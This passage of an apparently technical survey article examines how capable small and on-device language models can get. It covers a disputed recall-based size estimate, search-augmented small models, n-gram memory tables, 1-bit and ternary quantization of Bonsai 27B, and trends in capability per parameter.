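One problem was that the scoring code didn't match the paper. That version took off a full point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that a tier's score could go below zero, but the code counted any negative tier score as zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Models under 1B averaged about 0.05 with this floor and −0.39 without it, while models over 500B moved only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor therefore made the fitted line much flatter, so a frontier model's high score corresponded to a much larger size.

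The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several well-cited researchers share. For a Wikidata question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the listed answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 8 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the new number either, and take the size of the change as a sign that the method can't yet estimate the size of closed models. Li largely agreed in the comments and explained that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before release.

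The finding about time held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the calculation with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without the open-weight reference models, and both with and without the floor. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero every time. They object only to Li's claim to have "falsified" the densing law, which was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

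Li has since revised the paper to drop the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor no longer matters. The revision also removes 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and gives wide size ranges for closed models, such as 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li used a narrower test for shared names than Benjamin and Lawrence did, so some ambiguous questions probably remain.

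The new scoring rewards guessing. SmolLM2 360M, a tiny model that almost never declines to answer, got 18% in tier 7, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 7%. If newer open-weight models decline more often than older ones, this could hide a real improvement in recall. But the first version of the scoring, which penalized guessing but not declining, gave an equally flat trend of −0.0010 a month, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how the scoring treats guesses.

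### Can a small model look facts up instead?

A small model can use search to look up facts it hasn't stored. In *Lucy* (2025), a 1.7B model designed for phones answered 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using web search. Two 4B models from a related project scored 81% and 83%. When models answer from memory, SimpleQA scores depend on size almost as strongly as scores on Li's questions do, so search removed much of the disadvantage of being small.

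*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters on questions they could and couldn't answer from memory. Even with ideal search results, the 7B model got only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory right. Retrieved text also made 42% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model and the search method.

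For the 7B model with an ordinary search method, retrieval raised accuracy by 8 points on the 81.5% of questions it didn't know and lowered it by 51.2 points on the 18.5% it did:

$$0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 \approx -2.9 \text{ points}$$

Overall, the model did slightly worse with search than without it. Changing the prompt didn't help. A 3B model got 19.5% of a sample right without retrieval and at most 12.5% with it, using any of three prompts.

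Training probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Lucy's developers trained it to search, and it could search again if the first results didn't help. The other study gave retrieved passages to general-purpose models. It also counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a correct answer with a few extra words could have been marked wrong.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this training in *Search, Do not Guess*. They first found that small Qwen3 models with access to a search tool used it less than large ones did, although the small models knew less. Training the small models to copy a 32B model didn't solve this, because the 32B model often answers partly from memory, and a 1.7B model that does the same ends up guessing. The team therefore kept only the training examples in which the large model looked up everything it used.

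| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Frames | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, as released | 42.3 | 50.6 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained to always search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, as released | 58.2 | 71.5 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, as released | 60.3 | 73.1 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

All four models could search. The scores measure how closely an answer's words match the reference answer. HotpotQA and Bamboogle contain questions that combine a few facts, such as where a film's director was born. On these, the trained 1.7B model nearly matched an 8B model and came within three points of the 32B model.

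The model also scored best when it never relied on its memory. When it answered from memory only the 5% of search queries it was most confident about, its HotpotQA score fell by 4.8 points, while the 32B model's fell by 0.3.

### What search doesn't fix

The trained model did much worse on Frames and BrowseComp-Plus, where it is harder to work out what to search for. On BrowseComp-Plus, its score was less than half the 32B model's.

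To find out where small models fail, Liu and colleagues gave a 1.7B model 926 questions that the 32B model had answered correctly, along with the evidence the 32B model had found. The small model answered 74.7% correctly, compared with 47.9% when a 1.7B model did its own searching. The team concludes that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 47.9% appears to come from a different set of questions, which the team hadn't limited to those the 32B model answered correctly. Finding evidence is also not the only limit, since the small model still failed on about a quarter of the questions when given the evidence.

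These tests all begin with a question that calls for a fact. In ordinary use, people often don't know which fact matters. Someone who asks for help with a rental contract may not mention that a clause in it is illegal where they live, and a model that has never learned the rule is unlikely to look it up. A larger model can identify the problem even when the request is about something else. Search benchmarks hardly measure this, so they probably overstate how well search replaces knowledge stored in the model.

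Search also takes time. LFM2.5-2.6B needs 8 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro to read about a thousand tokens and write a short reply. The models trained to always search made between two and three searches per question, so an answer could take around 25 seconds, not counting network delays.

Unlike web search, a local document store works without a connection. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up roughly 27 GB, or perhaps 10 GB compressed. That is too much for a phone's memory, but it fits in flash storage, and the model would need to load only a few passages at a time. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a well-trained model could store the knowledge in those articles in only about 1.5 GB of weights. Text takes more space, but flash storage costs less per gigabyte than memory, and the text can be updated without retraining the model. A local copy of Wikipedia would still lack much of what people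 search the web for, such as news, prices and opening hours.

### Fact tables outside the main weights

Some newer designs keep part of a model's knowledge in a large table, separate from the weights that do the calculation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes one called Engram. At each position in the text, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens, known as an n-gram, into row numbers in the table. Each row holds a list of learned numbers. After "Alexander the Great", for example, the model would fetch the rows for that phrase, which could carry information about the person that the separate words don't.

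Engram first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple" so that they share rows. Different phrases can land on the same row by accident, so it looks up each phrase in several tables with different formulas, which makes it unlikely that two phrases will collide in all of them. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) writes the general form of the final step as

$$h' = h + R(h, e)$$

where $h$ is the model's current internal state, $e$ is the content of the fetched rows and $R$ decides how much of it to use. This lets the model ignore a row that doesn't fit the context.

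Such a table can be huge without slowing the model much, because each token needs only a few rows. For example, a table with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 10 GB, but if each token uses 16 rows of a thousand numbers, the model reads only 8 kilobytes of the table per token. A dense model with 10 GB of weights reads all 10 GB for each token. The choice of rows also depends only on the text, so the software can start fetching them before the calculation needs them. A mixture-of-experts model can't do this as easily, because it chooses its experts during the calculation.

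A gaming PC could therefore keep the table in its main memory and leave the graphics card's memory for the rest of the model. Phones and Macs have a single pool of memory, so they would have to keep the table in flash storage to free any memory. Edge0's 145B model may already keep such a table on its SSD.

Large developers have taken up the idea. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes n-gram tables for Alibaba's models. These tables can sit in ordinary memory and add almost no computation per token. *NGM* (2026) lists several other designs and notes that their main drawback is the need to train the table along with the model. *NGM* avoids this by building its n-gram entries from numbers the model already has, so it can't add facts the model never learned.

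Other methods fill the table without training it from scratch. In *Memory Grafting* (2026), an existing model processes common phrases of two to four tokens, and the table stores the model's internal state at the end of each phrase. A new model then learns to use these entries while the table stays fixed. The table in *The COUNT* (Magnusson, 2026) records which tokens most often follow each phrase in a body of text. Adding it to a model with 1B parameters reduced prediction error by the same amount as a 57% increase in training compute would have. Users can also swap in a table made from other text, such as medical or legal documents, without further training.

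It isn't clear how much these tables help with rare facts. Magnusson's 57% refers to predicting ordinary text, where common phrases count for far more than the founding years of museums. A table indexed by short phrases should help most when a question names its subject. It would help less when the question only describes the subject, such as "the bridge next to the old mill", because the phrase that indexes the right row doesn't appear. A fair test would be to put Li's questions to two models with the same main weights, one with a table and one without.

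## Experiments in shrinking models by using fewer bits per weight

A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a phone only at about one bit per weight. Whether phones can catch up this way depends on how much of its ability the model keeps after such heavy rounding.

### How rounding works

Quantization software splits a model's weights into groups and chooses one scale factor for each group. It then replaces every weight with a small whole number, which the model multiplies by the scale to get an approximate weight back. A simple 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and sets the scale so that the weight furthest from zero in the group becomes 7 or −7. Ternary weights can only be −1, 0 or +1 times the scale, and 1-bit weights only −1 or +1 times the scale.

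The table shows the same four weights rounded in all three ways. The ternary and 1-bit scales minimize the total squared error.

| Original weight | 4-bit, scale 0.10 | Ternary, scale 0.49 | 1-bit, scale 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| −0.47 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.38 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Average error | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Models tolerate small errors well because each step multiplies thousands of weights by inputs and adds the results, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Unusually large weights cause larger rounding errors in the rest of their group. If this group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1.0, and three of the four original weights would round to zero. Smaller groups limit this damage but need more scale factors.

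Bonsai 27B, PrismML's compressed model, has one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. A choice between three values carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585, bits, so the two versions of the model need

$$\log_2 3 + \frac{16}{128} \approx 1.71 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{16}{128} = 1.125 \text{ bits per weight}$$

### Rounding after training or during it

Most compressed models that people download are made by post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. This takes little compute, and the better methods use sample text to choose roundings that do little harm. In quantization-aware training, the model calculates with rounded weights while it is still learning. The training software also keeps a precise copy of each weight, where small corrections add up until they change the rounded value. The weights can therefore adjust during training to compensate for one another's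 rounding errors.

In *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, PrismML compares its versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B with ordinary builds of the same model. The table also includes 1-bit scores from a copy of PrismML's documentation that Hugging Face user squ0sh posted in *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*. MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, AIME 2026 is a math competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

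| Build | Bits per weight | Size | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 93.4 | 93.3 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | – | – | – | 85.0 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 88.9 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 88.1 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 82.8 | 87.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 |

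The ordinary 4-bit build loses almost nothing on these tests. The ordinary "2-bit" build, which actually uses 2.8 bits per weight, does badly on problems that need long reasoning but still does well on multiple-choice questions, so someone who tried it casually might not notice the damage.

Bonsai keeps far more of the model's skill at math and programming in a smaller file, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how well a model reasons. Knowledge seems to depend more on file size. The MMLU-Redux score falls with each smaller file, and 1-bit Bonsai scores lower on it than the ordinary 2-bit build, even though it easily beats that build at math.

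None of the 15 tests measures recall of rare facts, where the loss is probably larger. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in the biography experiments, the original 27B model could hold 54 billion bits of facts. 1-bit Bonsai's 3.9 GB file can hold at most 31 billion bits. If the original was close to its limit, 1-bit Bonsai must have lost over 40% of those facts.

### Bonsai 27B on phones and computers

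PrismML released Bonsai 27B in July 2026. The model uses low precision for all the large weight matrices in its language component, including those that many compressed models keep at higher precision. The component that processes images uses 4 bits per weight.

The ternary version's 5.9 GB was only a theoretical size at first. The software stored each three-valued weight in two bits, so the model took up 7.2 GB, too much for a phone. The 1-bit version does take up about 3.9 GB, or 4.2 GB in the format Apple's MLX software uses. With a 4,000-token conversation, its peak memory use in MLX was 5.9 GB, nearly all of the 6 GB available on a 12 GB iPhone. Storing the KV cache at 4 bits would leave room for roughly 20,000 tokens.

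| Device | 1-bit version, tokens per second | Ternary version, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11 | does not fit |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | up to 87 | up to 58 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | up to 163 | up to 134 |

These speeds come from PrismML. They are well below the limit set by memory bandwidth, which for a 3.9 GB file would be about 157 tokens a second on the M5 Max and 460 on the RTX 5090. Shrinking a model therefore increases its speed by a smaller factor than it reduces its size.

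On the iPhone, a full charge is enough for about 67,000 tokens. An answer of 16,000 tokens, the longest that the phone benchmark allows, would take about 25 minutes and use a quarter of the battery. Notebookcheck's *AI without the cloud* reports that the phone's chip starts to throttle after a little over five minutes. It also reports that, according to PrismML's chief executive, Babak Hassibi, Apple and other companies are testing the models, though he described the talks as very early.

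### What the 15 tests hide

PrismML reports that the ternary version keeps 95% of the original's performance overall and the 1-bit version keeps 90%, but the losses vary by category. The last column of the table below shows how much more often the 1-bit version fails than the original.

| Category | Full precision | Ternary | 1-bit | Increase in failures, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 77% |
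| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 60% |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70% |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 58% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 57% |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 47% |
| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 59% |

Math loses the fewest points, and PrismML describes math and coding as "nearly untouched", but math also has the largest relative increase in failures. The original model's score was already close to perfect, so even a large relative increase in errors lowers it by only a few points. On MATH-500, for example, the score fell only from 99.4 to 98.0, but wrong answers rose from 3 in 500 to 10 in 500. A user who asks one question will hardly notice the difference, but it matters much more in a long task, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

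Near-saturated tests also show little difference between good models. Qwen3.8 27B's 14-point lead over Qwen3.6 27B on the Artificial Analysis index shrank to 1.8 points on a similar set of tests that PrismML used in September. Tests that barely reflect such a large improvement could also fail to reveal a large loss.

The same objection applies to milder compression. General Instinct, another developer of compressed models, shrank a 122B model to 48 GB, or about 3.1 bits per weight. At 4.5 bits it would take 69 GB. By the rough rule used earlier, a 64 GB laptop can spare only 48 GB, so the compressed model comes close to fitting but leaves no room for the KV cache. Ordinary builds of Qwen3.6 27B lost much of their reasoning ability at close to this precision, and a high score on old benchmarks would be weak evidence that the 122B model has avoided the same loss.

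### Agent tasks exposed the damage

PrismML's next release came close to testing this objection. *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* (September 2026) presented a ternary version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, again at 5.9 GB. The ternary version kept 98.2% of the original's average score, and PrismML called it practically "lossless".

Users soon disagreed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2 27B*, reported that the first tests cast doubt on the claim, and later that the model got stuck in loops during long agent tasks. In November, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* confirmed that there had been a problem. It gave agent scores for Bonsai 2 alongside those of its replacement:

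| Test | Kind of task | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Harder software tasks | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs done by typing commands | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | Tasks across simulated apps | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench | Conversations that require tools | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
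| BigCodeBench | Short programming tasks | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Single programming problems | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 scored about four points lower than the original model on each of the two tests of short programming tasks, but it scored 42 points lower on AppWorld and zero on DeepSWE. Averaged over all seven tests, it kept about 75% of the original's score, not 98%.

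Small losses at each step can produce a drop this large. If an AppWorld task takes 20 steps and any error makes it fail, success rates of 93.2% and 51.2% correspond to 99.6% and 96.7% per step, a difference of about three points. Repetitive loops would lower the success rate further, because a model stuck in one never finishes the task.

Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the loss without getting bigger. *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that PrismML kept the format and the base model but changed the additional training so that the model would make better use of tool results and try a different approach after a failure. Bonsai 2.5 averages about 95% of the original's score on the seven tests.

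This suggests that much of Bonsai 2's weakness came from its training rather than its small file size. But the improvement may not extend to all agent work. PrismML chose and ran the tests, Bonsai 2.5 still trails the original by almost 11 points on Terminal-Bench, and Cornelißen describes the first community tests as mixed.

Independent evidence is limited but points to real losses. *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared Bonsai 2 with an ordinary 4-bit build of the same model on 47 items to be routed. Bonsai 2 wrote text 1.8 times as fast but got 12 items right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit build. All the items it lost went wrong in the same field. The test is too small to estimate the overall loss reliably, but it shows how compression can break one ability while barely changing a model's average.

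Four Signals' *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (2026) cites a Quesma test in which the model's performance held up at 4 bits but collapsed at 1 bit. The test came out a week before Bonsai 2, so it must have used other builds. It supports the idea that ordinary rounding fails at 1 bit but doesn't test PrismML's method.

### Did Bonsai work in the phone benchmark?

Artificial Analysis has scored a PrismML model in its phone benchmark but has no speed or memory results for it on the iPhone 17 Pro. The firm leaves these results out when a model doesn't fit on the phone or exceeds the time limit. The model is probably 1-bit Bonsai 27B, because PrismML's other language models at the time had 8B parameters or fewer and should have fit easily.

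The missing results mean that this benchmark doesn't independently confirm PrismML's phone speed of 11 tokens a second. Bonsai may still be able to run on the phone, because Artificial Analysis runs every model in llama.cpp, while PrismML measured that speed with Apple's MLX software.

The charts seem to list developers in order of their best result. If so, PrismML's model scored between 45 and 59, below the leading 3B models at 63. It would also have hit the 16,000-token limit more often than the best model from any other developer. That would fit with what PrismML later admitted, that Bonsai 2 was prone to excessive thinking and loops, and it would mean that the model lost points partly because its answers were long.

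In a rough comparison, a 27B model at 1 bit is not clearly better than a good 3B model at 4 bits. PrismML reports that 1-bit Bonsai scored 52% on IFBench, which tests instruction following. LFM2.5-2.6B, which has a tenth of the parameters and a smaller file, scored 59% in Artificial Analysis' tests. On MATH-500, Bonsai did slightly better than Nanbeige4.2-3B, with 98% against 96%. The testing conditions differed, and PrismML didn't run its tests on a phone, so small differences mean little.

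### Many coarse weights or fewer precise ones

A 4 GB file can hold 2B parameters at 16 bits each, 7B at 4.5 bits, 19B at 1.71 bits or 28B at 1.125 bits. The best choice depends on how quickly a parameter becomes less useful as its precision falls.

Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data, offer a way to describe this. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studied models of 0.8B to 3.9B parameters that were trained with low-precision weights. It replaced the number of parameters in a standard scaling law with a smaller, effective number:

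$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{(N \times f(b))^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $f(b)$ is the fraction of a full-precision parameter that a $b$-bit parameter is worth, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. At high precision, $f(b)$ approaches 1.

For a fixed file size, the best precision is the one with the highest $f(b)/b$. As an invented example, suppose a 4-bit weight is worth 0.9 of a full-precision weight and a 1-bit weight is worth 0.4. Four 1-bit weights fit in the space of one 4-bit weight and are worth 1.6 in total, so the 1-bit model would be better. If a 1-bit weight were worth only 0.2, the four would total 0.8 and the 4-bit model would be better.

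Low precision probably affects factual recall and reasoning differently. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's storage experiments, small models trained with 3-bit or three-valued weights held no more information per byte than 4-bit ones, so fitting more parameters into the same number of bytes by going below 4 bits probably doesn't improve recall. Bonsai's math scores suggest that low precision harms reasoning less.

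A larger model also has drawbacks that its file size doesn't reflect. It does more arithmetic for each token, which mainly slows down reading prompts. Bonsai reads 111 tokens a second on the iPhone, so a 2,000-token document takes 18 seconds. The developer also has to train all those parameters, although PrismML avoids most of that training by starting from Alibaba's finished models.

PrismML's own measure of efficiency doesn't settle the question. It defines "intelligence density" as

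$$\frac{-\log_2(1 - \text{score}/100)}{\text{size in GB}}$$

which gives 0.53 for 1-bit Bonsai, 0.40 for the ternary version and 0.155 for the ordinary 4-bit build. But the measure strongly favors small files. A 0.1 GB model that got only 10% of the questions right would score 1.5, nearly three times as high as 1-bit Bonsai, and would be useless. A better test would compare the best models of equal file size. Artificial Analysis plans to do this for phones, with heavily compressed large models competing against small ones at higher precision.

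### Why heavily trained models are harder to compress

Rounding does more harm to a model that has learned from more data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, for a model of a given size, the damage from post-training quantization has roughly this form:

$$\text{extra loss} = C \times \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}} \times e^{-b/\gamma_b}$$

The extra loss from rounding grows with the training data $D$, shrinks as the model gets larger, and shrinks by a constant factor with each additional bit. More training improves the unrounded model by less and less. Beyond a certain amount of data, the extra loss grows faster than the unrounded model improves, so further training makes the rounded model worse. This is probably because a heavily trained model makes fuller use of its weights, which leaves less redundancy to compensate for rounding errors.

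This is a problem for small models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text to make up for their size. Llama 3 8B, for instance, had nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter. But the formula is based on much smaller models than people now use, and it doesn't imply that every modern model has passed the harmful point. Qwen3.6 27B lost only 0.1 points on PrismML's tests at 5.2 bits per weight, though the tests could have missed some damage.

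Training at low precision from the start reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that models trained this way also get worse if given more than a certain amount of data. Larger models, higher precision and smaller groups of weights raise that limit, so a small 1-bit model would reach it first.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* also suggests that the usual 16-bit training and training below 4 bits may both be inefficient uses of a training budget. Training below 4 bits could still make sense for consumer devices, because a company that makes a model for millions of phones might accept expensive training in return for a smaller file.

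### How much further can the bits go?

Going from 16 bits per weight to about 4.5 makes a model 3.6 times smaller, usually with little loss in capability. Reducing that to Bonsai's 1.125 bits makes it another four times smaller, with much larger losses. Little further reduction is possible, since removing the scale factors entirely would save only another 11%, and each weight would still need one bit to record its sign.

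Better packing can shrink ternary models slightly further. Five ternary weights have $3^5 = 243$ combinations, which fit in the 256 values of a byte, so each weight can take 1.6 bits instead of 2. PrismML has already made most of this saving. The first ternary version took up 7.2 GB, and Bonsai 2 is available as a 5.9 GB download. PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that can run Bonsai 2.5, but a 5.9 GB model would leave almost none of a 12 GB iPhone's memory budget for the cache and overhead.

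A developer could go below one bit per weight only by removing weights or making several of them share the same stored bits. Both methods leave the model with fewer independent numbers to learn with, so they are closer to building a smaller model than to rounding the weights of a large one.

Further gains will have to come mostly from better training, more memory, or keeping facts outside the main weights. Better base models have already made a large difference. Willison noted that Qwen3.8 27B nearly ties with much larger models, and that result didn't come from using fewer bits. Bonsai 2.5's agent scores show that better training can also repair some of the damage from compression. For phones, the next step would be a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B with the same training, since both of PrismML's later 27B releases are ternary.

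## Trends in capability per parameter, and arguments about how small models could get

There is little left to gain from storing fewer bits per weight, so small devices can catch up mainly if developers get more capability out of each parameter. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest found that the best capability per parameter among open-weight models doubled about every three months. They called this trend the densing law.

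### How to measure capability per parameter

Dividing a test score by a model's size would mean little, because a model that scores 80% is not twice as capable as one that scores 40%. Xiao and colleagues instead convert each score into a size. They trained six reference models of 5 million to 830 million parameters on the same text, and used them to predict how a model of that family would score at any size. The effective size of any other model is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, and

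$$\text{capability density} = \frac{\text{effective size}}{\text{actual size}}$$

A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model would have a density of 3.

The prediction takes two steps. The first relates a reference model's error on the test answers, its loss $L$, to its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

The second step converts the loss into a test score using an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the score expected from random guessing and near the highest possible score. Most of the reference models score no better than chance, so the team fitted this curve to stronger models, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. To find a model's effective size, they work backwards from its score through both steps, always assuming a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

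The 2024 paper covers 29 models and five public tests of knowledge, logic, math and programming. The original Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B had reached about 3. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far, $\rho_{\max}$:

$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = At + B$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.0073, so density doubled every $\ln 2 / 0.0073 \approx 95$ days. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

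At that pace, shrinking a 1,000B model to 30B, a size that fits on a gaming card, would take about a year and a half:

$$\log_2 \frac{1000}{30} \approx 5.1 \text{ halvings}, \qquad 5.1 \times 3.5 \approx 18 \text{ months}$$

The calculation assumes that the 1,000B model has the best density of its day. Very large models usually don't, because few developers can afford to train them as thoroughly as small ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was among the strongest open-weight models of 2024, but its density was not among the highest. A small model can match such a model sooner than the calculation implies.

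### How far to trust the trend

All five tests are public, and Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. To limit this problem, Xiao's team tested only base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. This is only a partial fix, because many developers now mix question-and-answer data into the earlier training too.

The pace of improvement also depends on the skill. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no clear gain in recall of rare facts among models of the same size from 2023 to 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best scores at each model size and how they change over time. It found that larger models kept their advantage on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, even after post-training.

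Another weakness is that the reference models are tiny. A density of 3 gives Gemma 2 9B an effective size of about 27B, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors, because the calculation raises the loss to the power $1/\alpha$. Lowering the size-dependent part of a model's loss by 10% would increase its effective size by 42% if $\alpha$ were 0.3, and by 69% if $\alpha$ were 0.2.

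The formula can also exaggerate progress among the best models. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens cannot have a loss below $bD^{-\beta}$, however large it is. As the loss of a newer model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets close to that value, its effective size approaches infinity, and a modest improvement looks like a doubling. The same happens when a score approaches the top of the S-shaped curve. How much this inflates the trend depends on how close the best models are to these limits.

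Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked the recall study, consider the densing law "suspicious for many reasons". They object to its tiny in-house reference models, uncontrolled confounders and what they call statistical tricks. They also ask whether density has risen simply because developers put ever more computing power into small models. They did not work out these criticisms in detail, but the densing law's method supports the ones about reference models and computing power. The densing law team also has a stake in the result, since it develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in its data.

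However, a simpler method gives almost the same pace. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. This calculation needs no reference models, so they probably don't explain the rapid trend. But it shares the problem of public tests, and 35% is a modest score.

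### Estimates that reach into 2026

The published data behind the densing law end in April 2025. One pair of models from 2026 can't establish a trend, but it suggests that progress has not slowed since, at least on public benchmarks. About two months after GLM-5.2 was released, Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched its score on the Artificial Analysis index at less than 1/25 of its size. That is almost five halvings of size in two months, while the densing law would predict about half of one. The difference is partly because GLM-5.2 was large for its score and partly because Qwen3.8 27B reasons at great length.

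*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the models that run on a MacBook Pro. The best score on the same index rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months, which the article describes as doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice the pace of Moore's law. The comparison with Moore's law doesn't mean much, because the index has a maximum and its points are not units of ability. The article's list of models is more useful. Gemma 4 26B A4B scores 31 and takes up 14 GB, while the older GLM-4.6 scores 33 but needs about 110 GB, even at roughly 2 bits per weight. If those scores hold for the compressed files, the newer model is nearly as capable in about an eighth of the memory.

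### Why cheaper AI is not the same as smaller AI

Other researchers measure how quickly AI is becoming more efficient in terms of computing power or money. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which is also the basis of Epoch AI's index. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ grows with the logarithm of its training compute $F$, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it:

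$$C = k \log F + b$$

Better algorithms and data raise $b$. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, and $k$ averaged 0.168 when estimated within each of three Llama generations. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year. This estimate is very uncertain, since the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation is used for $k$. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on an earlier study.

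A developer can save training compute by using a smaller model or less text, since training takes about $6 \times N \times D$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. The usual rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and text shrink together. Under that rule, a sixfold saving each year makes the model only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times smaller each year, and going from 1,000B to 30B parameters takes about four years.

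Developers deliberately train small models on more than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, which improves the models without increasing the compute needed to run them. Training Llama 3 8B took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, enough to train a model of about 77B parameters at that ratio. Size can therefore fall faster than training compute. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which include many of the best small ones.

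Prices are an even less direct guide to size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms, an estimate that removes the effect of cheaper chips and uses only open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost. On the science test GPQA Diamond, prices fell fastest for the most capable models, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the weakest.

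A company serving many users at once can offer a huge mixture-of-experts model cheaply, but a 1,000B-parameter model still takes up over 560 GB at 4.5 bits per weight.

| Source | What falls for a given level of ability | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | Number of parameters | about 11 |
| *Small models, big threats* | Number of parameters | about 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute | about 6 (1 to 50) |
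| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 |
| *The Price of Progress*, better algorithms only | Price of running a benchmark | about 3 |

### What made small models better

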